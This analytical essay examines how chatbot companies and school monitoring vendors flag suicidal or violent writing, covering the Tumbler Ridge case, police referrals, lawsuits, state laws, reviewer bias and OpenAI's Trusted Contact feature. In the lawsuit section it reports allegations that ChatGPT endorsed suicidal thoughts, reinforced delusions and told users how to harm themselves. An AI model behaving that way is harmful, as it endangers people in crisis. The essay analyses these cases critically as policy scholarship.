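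After the Loris affair, WIRED's *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line's Data Sharing* asked readers to imagine texting a crisis line and learning that their conversation would help build a customer-service product. Many would probably say they would stop texting, but people who say this when calm might still text when they are alone at three in the morning. Conversely, a student who says that monitoring doesn't bother her may still delete a sentence before she finishes it.

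A survey by Ajmani and colleagues gives some support to the worry that flagging will deter people in a crisis from confiding in chatbots. About a third of the respondents had turned to a chatbot because they feared judgment from the people around them. If the chatbot might alert those same people, it no longer offers what drew this group to it. The survey can't show how common this motive is, but the respondents were explaining what they had done in a crisis.

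Other behavior suggests that mild responses don't silence people. The chatbot Ash had already given a crisis line to the woman who told it she had wanted to cut herself, and she kept confiding in it. She is one person, and a helpline number on a screen alerts nobody else. An alert to her parents might have ended the conversations.

Monitoring can also block messages that people do choose to send. Student journalists in Lawrence, Kansas, pointed out that Gaggle kept flagged emails from reaching their recipients, according to the Student Press Law Center's *Lawrence HS censors student journalists after they sue district* (2025). If a student emailed a counselor to say that she wanted to die, Gaggle might therefore have held up the message because of its urgent content. A quick alert could make up for the delay, but only if a reviewer judged the email correctly.

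The journalists also objected that Gaggle was collecting confidential reporting material from their Google Drives. The district eventually agreed to block the software from accessing their files, but it did not exempt other students who wrote about private matters.

An operator could hardly detect a chilling effect from its own figures. Suppose that 1,500 of a million users are at risk, and that a fifth of them stop writing about it after reading about an arrest. A system with 90 percent sensitivity would then flag 1,080 at-risk users instead of 1,350, though its sensitivity among those who still write would be unchanged. The operator might conclude from the drop in flags that its users were doing better, while 300 people had lost whatever relief or encouragement they used to get from writing.

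Researchers would therefore need data from outside the monitored system. If districts adopted the software in random order, as in the trial suggested earlier, they could count how often students went to a counselor on their own. A drop in these visits at the monitored schools would be strong evidence of harm. If students wrote less on school accounts but saw counselors as often as before, the chilling effect would matter much less.

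### The woman who used Claude as a diary

Flagging can deter only people who know about it, and a woman in Florida apparently did not know. According to her arrest report, she told Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, on September 26, 2026, that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next day she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, a team of reviewers read them, and the company reported her to the police. Deputies arrested her at home.

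Constantin (2026) reports in *'You are never truly anonymous'* that prosecutors charged a woman on September 30 under a Florida law against written threats of a mass shooting or terrorism, and that her arraignment was set for November 2. The charge is a second-degree felony. The sheriff, Carmine Marceno, told a local broadcaster that she had described using AI like a "diary". Wilkins (2026) writes in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that she was apparently unaware that Anthropic's employees could read her chats.

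This flag was for violence, the threat named a target, and the message about the gun made it more alarming, so the decision to report her is easier to defend than most of the school alerts described above. Anthropic also had a recent example of what can happen when a company stays silent. In February 2026, a person carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI staff had known about the shooter's ChatGPT logs, which human reviewers had received months before the attack.

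Her case still matters for people in distress, because many of them also use a chatbot like a diary, where people write things they don't mean, or mean only for an evening. Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to share data with the police when it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm "to any person", which could cover suicidal users as well as violent ones. People who read about the arrest can't easily tell which of their own entries would lead to a call to the police.

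Such arrests may become better known. This was at least the third such conversation to reach the police since August, according to the headline of *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* (Downing, 2026). Marceno said users "need to understand that you are never truly anonymous". Knowing this may deter some people from making threats, but it may also deter people who only want somewhere to write about wanting to die.

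### People who want someone to notice

Supporters of flagging reply that many people who write about despair hope somebody will notice. This is surely true of some. A person who tweets that she can't go on may be waiting to see who answers. Samaritans built its Radar app for people like her, so that a friend who had missed the tweet would get a second chance to see it. The charity later said many people had responded well to the app.

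The survey by Ajmani and colleagues partly supports this argument. Some respondents had nobody else available at the time and might have welcomed a call, while those who feared judgment might have dreaded one. The researchers did not ask whether people would want a chatbot to alert someone for them, though the answer would matter more here than anything else in the survey.

People may also want one person to notice and not another. A teenager who hopes her best friend will notice what a post hints at may be horrified if her father gets a text message about it. Radar at least sent its alerts to people who already followed the writer. A school system sends them to administrators, and a chatbot company may send them to parents or the police, none of whom the writer chose as readers.

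Supportiv, an anonymous group-chat service, offers the closest evidence of how people respond when someone notices their distress immediately. When its moderators asked flagged users about suicide, thousands admitted the danger to a stranger, or at least did not deny it. But the service did not know their names, so admitting it could not bring a parent or police officer to their door.

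## Who pays for a wrong flag and who pays for a missed one

The company or school that runs a flagging system sets the threshold, and the people whose writing is flagged have no say in it. A mistake also has different consequences for the operator than for the person who wrote the message. Critics often argue that this leads operators to flag too many people, because a missed case can bring a lawsuit and bad headlines, while a false positive does them almost no harm.

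### Who bears each error

| | After a wrong flag | After a miss |
|---|---|---|
| **The user** | Embarrassment, a lasting record and, at worst, a police visit or a psychiatric hold | No help when it might have mattered, and possibly death |
| **The family** | A frightening evening and some lost trust, or legal bills if police act | Bereavement, and sometimes a lawsuit that lasts for years |
| **School staff** | Hours spent on alerts that lead nowhere, and students who confide less | Grief, blame and possibly a suit claiming that they should have known |
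| **Reviewers** | More distressing text to read, with less time for each message | Other people second-guessing a decision made in seconds |
| **Crisis lines** | Contacts from people who didn't need them | A call that never comes |
| **Police** | Wasted visits, a few of which turn dangerous | A death or an attack to respond to |
| **The company** | Reviewers' wages, complaints and some lost users | Lawsuits, headlines and pressure for new laws |

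Users and their families have the most at stake from both wrong flags and missed ones. The difference between the two errors is greatest for the company, because a wrong flag adds a little to its wage bill and a missed one can lead to a court case.

Schools spend staff time on mistaken flags, which the vendor's price leaves out. Officials in Lawrence, Kansas, dismissed roughly 800 alerts. If each had taken half an hour, the total would be about 400 hours, or ten working weeks for one person.

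### When a company gains by over-flagging

The cost formula from earlier weighs the full harm of each error. A company that looks only at its own losses will set a different threshold. If it bears a share f of the harm from a false flag and a share m of the harm from a miss, it will flag someone when

p > (f × C_FP) / (f × C_FP + m × C_FN).

If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false flag, the right threshold for flagging someone is about a 5 percent risk. A company that bears a tenth of the harm from false flags and half the harm from misses would flag anyone above 1 percent. If it bore the same share of the harm from false flags but only a fiftieth of the harm from misses, it would flag only people above 20 percent.

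So critics need to show both that false positives do a company little harm and that it bears a larger share of the harm from misses than from false positives. A company bears none of the harm from a miss that nobody traces back to it. Sophie Rottenberg's parents learned what she had told ChatGPT only because a friend opened her laptop months after she died.

### The lawsuits over deaths

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, blame ChatGPT for his suicide in April 2025. They allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content and that nobody stepped in. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

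In early 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 such cases, including the Raines' (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By December 1 there were 33 (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. If it is a product, the families can win by showing that a defect in its design caused the harm, without proving that OpenAI was careless.

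In April a federal judge refused to pause another wrongful death suit against OpenAI, over a man who killed his mother and then himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). Florida sued the company in June, and eight more state attorneys general sued on October 14, mainly alleging that it falsely claimed its products were safe (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

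This pressure is real, but most of it concerns what ChatGPT told people. Plaintiffs in the coordinated cases allege that it reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). A company could respond to those claims by changing the chatbot's replies, without alerting anyone about a user.

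Some families argue that the company should have called for help. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026, alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services after Mathias asked whether he should kill himself. If a jury accepted that argument, the company could owe damages for a missed alert.

Detection can also increase a company's legal exposure. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have foreseen the attack and had no legal duty to alert anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A company will find it harder to argue that it could not foresee an attack if its software had flagged the attacker's account. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company either to scan less or to act on nearly everything the scan finds.

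In August 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts let a mother's wrongful-death suit against the city of Northampton go to trial. The mother alleges that her daughter's high school failed to investigate bullying before the girl killed herself. *Judge allows wrongful death lawsuit over Northampton High bullying, student suicide* (Cammalleri, 2026) reports that the judge found a public school owes a duty of care to a student "at foreseeable risk of suicide". The reported ruling doesn't concern monitoring software, but an alert sent to a school would make it much easier to argue that a student's risk was foreseeable.

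The attorneys general also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. A company that reads more of teenagers' conversations to avoid lawsuits over missed flags may make lawsuits over data collection more likely.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of a person who had described scenarios involving gun violence. Van Dort recounts in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that about a dozen employees reviewed the posts. OpenAI banned the account but didn't tell the police, because it had not found "credible and imminent planning" of violence. In February 2026 that person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

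In a letter to Canada's AI minister on February 26, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the company had loosened its criteria for reporting users to the police. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, and OpenAI would have reported the account under the new criteria. O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI's system for catching banned users had missed a second account used by the shooter, which the company discovered only after the shooter's name became public.

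O'Leary dated the work on the looser criteria to "several months" before the letter, so the shooting probably sped up a change that was already under way. The letter's new promises were to keep strengthening the criteria, give Canadian police a direct contact, get better at catching banned users who return, and periodically reassess the thresholds of the software that looks for violence.

The software flagged the account, but people decided not to call the police. In hindsight that was a terrible miss. Whether the threshold was wrong in June 2025 depends on what share of users whose accounts looked the same to the reviewers went on to attack somebody. If it was one in ten, reporting all of them would be an easy decision. If it was one in 10,000, then for every attacker, police would have visited 9,999 people who were never going to hurt anyone. OpenAI has not published this figure, which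 would help most in judging the decision.

### Referrals to police, and what happens with self-harm

OpenAI treats threats to others differently from threats to oneself. Under its *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), software flags a conversation, trained staff read it in context, and the company notifies police if there is an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

OpenAI's clearest statement on self-harm dates from August 2025, when it wrote that it was not referring self-harm cases to police, to respect the privacy of what people tell ChatGPT. The April 2026 policy keeps to that approach and doesn't mention police for suicidal users. Besides the alerts to parents of teenagers, it announced a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact for OpenAI to notify if the user might need support.

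OpenAI makes one qualification, for teenagers. In *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), it wrote that it would share only what "parents or emergency responders" needed to protect a teen at risk of serious self-harm. For adults, the protection is a policy that OpenAI can change. The American Stored Communications Act generally bars companies from giving users' messages to the government, but it already allows them to do so when they believe in good faith that there is an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury to any person. "Any person" includes the user, and the exception still covers a company that is sincerely mistaken. Van Dort notes that nothing in the Act requires a report.

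OpenAI announced on October 30, 2026, that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company omitted figures for earlier quarters, a breakdown by country or type of threat, and the number of referrals that led to arrests. It also did not say how many referrals were mistaken. Without an earlier figure, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the looser criteria led to more referrals.

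The company wrote that the referrals were disrupting violent plots, and it linked to a news report about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. The authorities accused him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. He left custody on August 13, after 54 days, but had to wear an electronic tag and stay away from the boy.

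If he meant it, the referral may have saved a child's life. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over only his client's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. Those replies could show whether he was planning something, writing fiction or following the chatbot's lead. If the lawyer is right about the handover, investigators had less context than OpenAI's reviewers. Either way, the criminal case is unresolved, so it is weak evidence that the referral disrupted a plot.

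Violence referrals also affect people who are only distressed. Unwanted thoughts of hurting a loved one are a well-known symptom of obsessive-compulsive disorder, and people who have them are usually horrified and don't act on them. Someone who confesses such thoughts to a chatbot may name no target date or weapon, which would have counted in their favor under the old criteria. OpenAI now has mental-health experts help with difficult cases, which should prevent some of these mistakes. According to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026), the company is also letting ChatGPT end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence, and may pause the account if that happens repeatedly. Someone trying to talk through unwanted thoughts could lose the conversation.

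### False alarms cost operators something too

A school district that gets too many pointless alerts can drop the vendor. The districts in Lawrence, Kansas, and Durham, North Carolina, have both dropped Gaggle. Gaggle also advertises its human reviewers, which it would have little reason to do if its customers didn't care about false alarms.

The vendor's customer is the school district, which notices when its counselors are overworked but may never hear from the student who decided not to confide in anyone. The vendor therefore has good reason to cut the false alarms that waste staff time and much less reason to cut the ones that only embarrass a student.

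Chatbot users can complain or leave, and some adults complained when ChatGPT moved them to a different model in September 2025. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, OpenAI argued against reporting users to the police too readily, saying that "overenforcement" can distress young people and their families and raise privacy concerns. OpenAI had an interest in making that argument because it was defending its failure to call the police, but the argument is correct.

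Some systems also alert too little, as ChatGPT for Teens did on the new accounts that the Youth AI Safety Institute tested. A company that cared only about avoiding blame for misses would be unlikely to design its alerts that way on purpose. Meta alerts parents even when a teenager's intent is ambiguous. OpenAI and Meta both face American courts and have faced state attorneys general over harm to young people, yet their parent alerts seem to err in opposite directions.

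Fear of being blamed for a miss therefore doesn't alone determine where a company sets its threshold. It probably matters most right after a disaster, when a company has to explain a particular death and nobody is asking about the people it wrongly flagged. It also matters most for measures like a helpline banner, because an operator that shows the banner too often loses almost nothing and can later prove that it offered help.

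### Laws that require detection

Since January 2026, California's SB 243 has required operators of companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs through human-like conversation, to have a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm. If a user expresses either, the operator must refer them to a crisis service such as a hotline. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many referrals they made. New York's law on AI companions, in effect since November 2025, requires operators to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

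Hanson's *Mandating "Evidence-Based" Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, reports that nearly a dozen states had recently enacted laws on suicide detection in chatbots. Individuals can sue under the laws in California, New Hampshire, Oregon and Washington. Several of the laws require "evidence-based methods" of detection, but Hanson knows of no validated method that works at scale outside clinical settings. The laws also leave "suicidal ideation" undefined and set no specific threshold at which a chatbot must end a conversation.

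An operator in that position can easily protect itself by showing the hotline number at the slightest hint of crisis, and SB 243 doesn't penalize it for doing so. A user who gets the banner after complaining about an exam has suffered no violation to sue over, and the annual count of referrals will include that banner without marking it as a mistake. A rising count could mean more people in crisis, a more sensitive classifier or more jokes that set it off. The reports will also leave out the warning signs a chatbot misses. Hanson describes a test in which someone wrote "I wonder about death lately", and the chatbot treated it as a philosophical question and gave no crisis resources.

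The lack of a remedy for people wrongly flagged does little harm when the required response is only to show a phone number, and on this point the American laws are sensible. Draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 for human-like AI services went much further. When a user explicitly raised suicide or self-harm, a person had to take over the conversation and the operator had to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. This would reach people whom a banner doesn't, but it would also turn each false positive into a phone call to a relative, so the lack of a remedy would matter far more.

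Privacy law comes closest to protecting people who are wrongly flagged. Washington's My Health My Data Act treats software's inferences about a person's mental state as health data and restricts what companies can do with them. Washington, like some other states, also requires detection, so an operator there has to infer who may be suicidal and then handle that inference under strict limits. Hanson sees this as a conflict that lawmakers still have to resolve. The combination could work reasonably well for users if companies detect risk, show the hotline and then delete the inference, but companies that want to defend themselves in court will want to keep it.

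In the EU, the Digital Services Act also requires online platforms to tell the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Suicide isn't a crime in EU countries, so a message about wanting to die doesn't trigger this duty unless it also suggests danger to someone else.

### The Lawrence lawsuit

Public school students in the United States can challenge monitoring on constitutional grounds, unlike chatbot users, because public schools are part of the government, which the Constitution limits. In August 2025, nine current and former students sued the school district in Lawrence over its monitoring. They claim that scanning and removing their files violates the First Amendment's protection of speech and the press and the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. The district argues that it uses such software to comply with laws such as the federal Children's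 Internet Protection Act, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge finds Lawrence school district violated open records law* (2026).

In April 2026, Judge Kathryn Vratil dismissed the claims against the school board and removed the high school's principal and assistant principal as defendants. She also dismissed the graduates' requests for an order to stop the monitoring, because the district's policies no longer apply to them. A graduate could still seek money for past harm. Her reason is legally sound, but it makes the monitoring hard to challenge, because only a current student can get a court to end it. The students sued in August 2025 and the jury trial is set for January 2027, so anyone who was about to start their last year of high school when they sued will have graduated before the trial.

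The students have already won a side dispute over public records. In October 2025 they requested records about the district's switch from Gaggle to a similar product, ManagedMethods. The district estimated that the requests could involve 10,000 documents and cost almost $13,000 to process, and months later it had produced nothing. Vratil ruled that the district had broken the Kansas Open Records Act and had not acted in good faith, then ordered it to pay more than $113,000 of the students' legal fees (Schneider, 2026, *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*).

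The fee award alone would be about a third of what the district in Vancouver, Washington, agreed to pay for three years of Gaggle. The case is one of the few in which monitoring has cost a district a large, visible sum, but the money was for hiding records, not for wrongly flagging anyone.

The students mainly claim that the district had no right to search their files in this way, whether or not the software flagged them correctly. If they lose, a student whose short story the software wrongly flagged as a suicide note will still have no clear way to get the flag corrected. The student journalists allege that the district never honored even the exemption it had promised them.

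A person wrongly flagged by a chatbot company can't make these constitutional claims against it, because companies like OpenAI and Meta are private. They could sue police officers who acted unreasonably. A suit against the company would face the good-faith exception for emergencies and usually a privacy policy that warned that this could happen. OpenAI lets people appeal its enforcement decisions, such as bans, but an appeal can't undo a police visit.

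### The missing error rates

Companies publish many numbers about their monitoring, but rarely the ones that would show how often it is wrong. Gaggle advertises how many billions of items it scans. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026, and 28 emergency requests from governments for user data. The company can evidently publish exact counts, but it gave the number of its police referrals only as "over 200".

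In one quarter, OpenAI contacted the authorities on its own initiative about seven times as often as governments had made emergency requests in the previous six months.

The usual defense of secrecy is Facebook's argument that users could game the system. That is a fair reason to withhold a word list or a threshold, but not error rates, because knowing that 60 percent of flags are false doesn't help a person avoid being flagged.

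Liability is a more plausible motive. A published false-alarm rate would help a wrongly flagged person show that the company knew its software was unreliable, and a published miss rate would help a bereaved family do the same. A company that never calculates these rates can't be made to hand them over in court. OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, covering violence prevention and how well its safeguards work. Rijo notes that it hasn't committed to any particular metrics, so it's unclear whether the first report will include mistaken referrals.

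### Should companies report more people?

After Tumbler Ridge, Canadian ministers wanted companies to go to the police sooner. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, said that "internal review alone is not sufficient when public safety is at stake". Sean Fraser, the justice minister, threatened legislation if OpenAI didn't change its approach quickly, and David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called for national rules on when AI companies must contact police.

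The families of the eight people killed can argue that OpenAI employees had read the messages and discussed calling the police, and that the company would have lost almost nothing by calling. They have no reason to trust a private company to make that decision alone, especially one that faces no penalty under Canadian or American law for staying silent.

Van Dort proposes requiring companies to report serious threats to a tipline, where independent experts would decide which ones the police should see. The proposal follows the American system for child sexual abuse material, in which companies must report what they find but don't have to look for it. Independent review would probably lead to better decisions in hard cases, and the experts would have less reason than a company to think about lawsuits.

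The risk is that the tipline will receive too many reports to assess carefully. A company that faces fines for not reporting, and pays nothing for a mistaken report, will send in anything doubtful. OpenAI made 126,597 child-abuse reports in six months under a system like this. That number is an imperfect guide to how many threats a company would report, since an abusive image is usually easier to recognize than a sincere threat and may also be more common. But if the tipline received even a tenth as many reports about threats, its experts would have to assess about 70 a day from one company. They might then have no more time for each case than Gaggle's reviewers do.

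Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, argues against lower reporting standards in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* because they would encourage companies to watch their users more closely and expose people to police investigations over private writing. Because nearly everything people write passes through some company, the same logic would apply to emails and stored documents. Geist thinks OpenAI should be judged on whether its process was sound and whether the company followed it. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, adds that police lack the expertise to evaluate much of this material, including messages from people with mental-health problems.

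Geist would first require companies to disclose their standards for escalating a case and how many reports they make to police each year. Governments could then set uniform rules if those standards proved too strict. This is the better first step, because Canada's ministers were demanding a lower threshold without knowing how many people it would cover. However, it is slow and would not have stopped the shooting.

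The yearly totals would not be enough, though. Like the figure of 200 referrals, they would show how often companies call the police but not how often the companies are wrong. Only the police know what they found when they got there, so they would have to report that too.

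## Safeguards and what each one fixes

Better figures from companies and the police would show how often flags are wrong, but they wouldn't prevent mistaken visits. Other safeguards work between the flag and the response, or limit what happens to the record afterward. Few people have tested any of these in live use, so the arguments for most of them rely on arithmetic and on evidence from related fields such as radiology.

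### Human review

Human review is meant to remove false positives before they cause harm. In the example of a million users, the software raises 1,350 correct flags and 9,985 false ones. Suppose a person reads every flagged conversation before any alert goes out, keeps 90 percent of the correct flags and rejects 90 percent of the false ones. That leaves 1,215 correct alerts and about 999 false ones, so the PPV rises from 12 percent to 55 percent. But the reviewer also rejects the flags of 135 people who are at risk, which raises the number missed from 150 to 285.

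Review prevents about 67 false alerts for each extra miss. If a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alert, review increases the total harm. If it does five times as much, review cuts the total harm by about three-quarters. A helpline banner should therefore appear without review, while an alert to a parent should wait for a reviewer. The 135 people whose flags the reviewer wrongly rejects will then still have seen the banner.

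Careful reviewers can sort flags well, as clinicians did in the Ash audit when they rejected 231 of 276. But they were doing research, and nobody was waiting for their verdict. Reading 11,335 flagged conversations at five minutes each would take about 945 hours, a working week for 24 people. At twelve seconds each, the pace critics attribute to Gaggle's reviewers, it would take 38 hours. That would cost much less, but the 90 percent figures would then be unrealistic.

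Reviewers may also defer to the machine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. To establish trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 percent to 46 percent.

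The same thing happens in autism diagnosis, a field closer to mental health. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, participants were right 62.5 percent of the time when a support tool suggested the correct diagnosis and 40 percent when it suggested a wrong one. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality warns that human review only works if people check the output effectively and consistently, which they don't always do.

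The table shows how deference would change the worked example. The reviewer in the last row accepts half of the flags without thinking and judges the other half as carefully as before.

| | Correct alerts | False alerts | PPV | At risk but missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% | 150 |
| Careful reviewer | 1,215 | 999 | 55% | 285 |
| Reviewer who defers half the time | 1,282 | 5,492 | 19% | 218 |

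The mammogram experiment may exaggerate the danger of reviewers accepting flags too readily, because its imaginary product was usually right, while flagging software is wrong about most of the people it flags. A reviewer who has rejected seven flags in a row could easily start dismissing them by habit and reject the eighth, which is real.

Some evidence suggests that people reason better with AI advice when they are told how reliable it is. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked through six written cases with access to ChatGPT's advice, which contained serious planted errors in three. Some also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and a traffic-light rating of each piece of advice, calculated from the judgments of three other models. They reasoned significantly better than the others. A flagging company could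 tell its reviewers what share of flags turn out to be false. It could also hide the software's score until the reviewer has decided, and mix in conversations with a known answer to measure how often each reviewer gets them wrong.

The table doesn't show the loss of privacy that review causes. A stranger reads the conversations of all 9,985 people whom the software wrongly flagged, including the 8,986 whom the reviewer then clears. *aipsy-judge* (2026), a paper on an automated judge for chatbot conversations, defends over-flagging on the grounds that a false positive "costs a human a second look". That is true for the screening team, but the second look is part of the harm to the person who wrote the message.

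Showing the reviewer only the flagged sentence would protect the writer's privacy, but it would hide the ten messages about organic chemistry that explain the sentence. A better way to protect privacy is to ask the writer what she meant before a stranger reads anything, as the school chatbot Alongside does. Reviewers cannot help the 150 people the software missed, because those people's conversations never reach the queue.

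### Consent in advance

An alert is less of a betrayal if the person chose who would receive it. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England's health service, reports in *Rationale and impact* that people who have harmed themselves experience it as a breach of trust when professionals share information without their consent. Relatives often want to be more involved, but NICE concluded that staff should still seek the person's consent, especially before telling family.

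ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature applies this idea to adults. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), published on May 7, describes how it works:

1. The user names one other adult in ChatGPT's settings.
2. That person receives an invitation that explains the role and has a week to accept it.
3. If software later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch first, and suggests ways to start the conversation.
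4. A small team of trained people reviews the case. OpenAI aims to finish this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers see a serious concern, the contact gets a short message by email, text or app notification. It gives the general reason and a link to expert advice, but no details or transcript of the chat.

The user can change or remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw. OpenAI acknowledges that a notification may not always reflect what the person is going through.

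This design fixes several problems with alerts to parents and police. A user with a violent partner can name her sister instead. Users who sign up know that a company may act on what they type, which apparently surprised the Florida woman who used Claude like a diary. The warning also lets the user call the contact herself, which is probably better than any message from OpenAI. However, the steps don't include an obvious way for the user to explain that a flagged message was, for example, only a joke about an exam.

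Leaving out the transcript protects the user but puts the contact in a difficult position. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises them to check in calmly, ask directly about suicide, and call emergency services if they believe the person is in immediate danger. A friend who gets the message at midnight and can't reach the user may well call the police, while knowing much less than the reviewer who sent the alert. This is still better than the company calling the police, since a friend may know that the user is working a night shift, but it doesn't prevent police involvement.

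The bigger weakness is that the feature helps only people who have turned it on, and few users are likely to come across it. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that the reporter, Rhitu Chatterjee, and several other users had never received a prompt about it. When a colleague who had never used ChatGPT set up an account, the app didn't mention the feature during sign-up. When asked about it by voice, the chatbot suggested that the feature might belong to another app, and acknowledged it only after Chatterjee corrected the mistake. OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact didn't yet work with voice, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone who types about suicidal thoughts. The company reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

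Adoption matters more than anything else about the design. If 5 percent of users enrolled, and people at risk enrolled at the same rate as everyone else, the feature would cover 75 of the 1,500 people at risk in the worked example. With a careful reviewer, it would send about 110 alerts, 50 of them false. The false alerts would at least go to people the users had chosen, but the feature would do nothing for the other 1,425 people at risk.

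People at risk may be less likely than others to enroll. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide-prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people seriously considering suicide tend to believe they are a burden on others. A nudge from a chatbot may not overcome that belief. But in focus groups run by the nonprofit Now Matters Now, people with experience of suicidal thoughts asked for something like this, which they wanted to set up while they were thinking clearly.

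Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins said that ideally OpenAI would offer the feature to all users before any emergency. The case of Sophie Rottenberg, who told only ChatGPT how bad things were, supports this. NPR reports that she spent the summer of 2024 traveling and had climbed Kilimanjaro, and that her mental health had worsened by Thanksgiving. If ChatGPT had offered her the feature that summer, she might have named her best friend without much thought. By the winter she was hiding her condition from that friend. A question at sign-up, with an easy way to decline, would cost OpenAI very little.

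### Graded responses

Grading means reserving forceful responses for stronger evidence. It follows from the cost-based thresholds described earlier, and it reduces the harm of a false flag without requiring a more accurate classifier.

| What the operator knows | Response |
|---|---|
| One ambiguous message | Show a helpline number and ask what the writer meant |
| Clear suicidal thoughts, but no plan | Offer to connect the writer with a counselor or crisis line |
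| A serious concern that a trained reviewer has confirmed | Alert someone the writer chose, or, for a child, an adult who is not part of the problem |
| A stated plan for the near future, and no other way to reach the writer | Call emergency services |

Current systems have least to offer in the middle of this scale. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describes the warm handoff, in which a professional personally connects someone to the next source of care. It cites research on adolescents with depression and anxiety that found warm handoffs significantly more effective than electronic referrals. A chatbot that displays a phone number and ends the conversation is much closer to an electronic referral. According to participants in the workshop for which the primer was written, how a chatbot could make a warm handoff remains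 largely unsolved.

Operators also have good reasons not to call the police by default. Saltz and Leibowicz report that some people with experience of suicidal crises won't call a helpline for fear of an involuntary hold. They knew of no chatbot company referring self-harm cases to the police in early 2026. A company that started doing so might lose the trust of the people it wanted to reach. Under English guidelines, when someone has self-harmed but doesn't need urgent physical care, ambulance staff should seek advice from mental-health professionals where necessary and discuss alternatives to the emergency department. An operator with time to make a call could often start with a mental-health service too.

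NICE's *Self-harm* (2022) tells health workers not to use risk assessment tools and scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment and who is sent home. It also rules out sorting people into low, medium and high risk for either purpose. Instead, it tells staff to find out what the person needs and how to keep them safe. It also rejects punitive and criminal-justice responses to frequent self-harm, such as prosecution.

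The committee's reasons were that the tools can't predict accurately, that people who are refused care because of a score may harm themselves again, and that a label makes risk look fixed when it changes. The University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used* gives evidence for the first reason, summarizing a study that followed patients after self-harm. Most of the scales did no better than clinicians' or patients' own ratings, and some did considerably worse. If patients' own ratings work as well as a scale, a chatbot should ask users how much danger they are in before it scores them.

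Seyedsalehi and Fazel criticise this advice in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, arguing that NICE's review included very little evidence and drew conclusions that were too definite for it. They may be right about the review, but their objection does little to support scoring chat messages, because those systems have even less evidence behind them. The guidelines also concern people who have already harmed themselves, among whom the base rate is far higher than among school pupils or chatbot users.

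A graded scheme that sorts people into categories would break NICE's rule if the operator treated the categories as predictions or used a low score to refuse someone help. Under the same guidelines, staff should establish early on whether there is immediate concern for the person's safety, which is a judgment about the present. An operator can stay close to this advice by basing the force of its response on the evidence and offering help to anyone who wants it. It should also let the category lapse within days, so that nobody stays "high risk" in a file because of one bad night.

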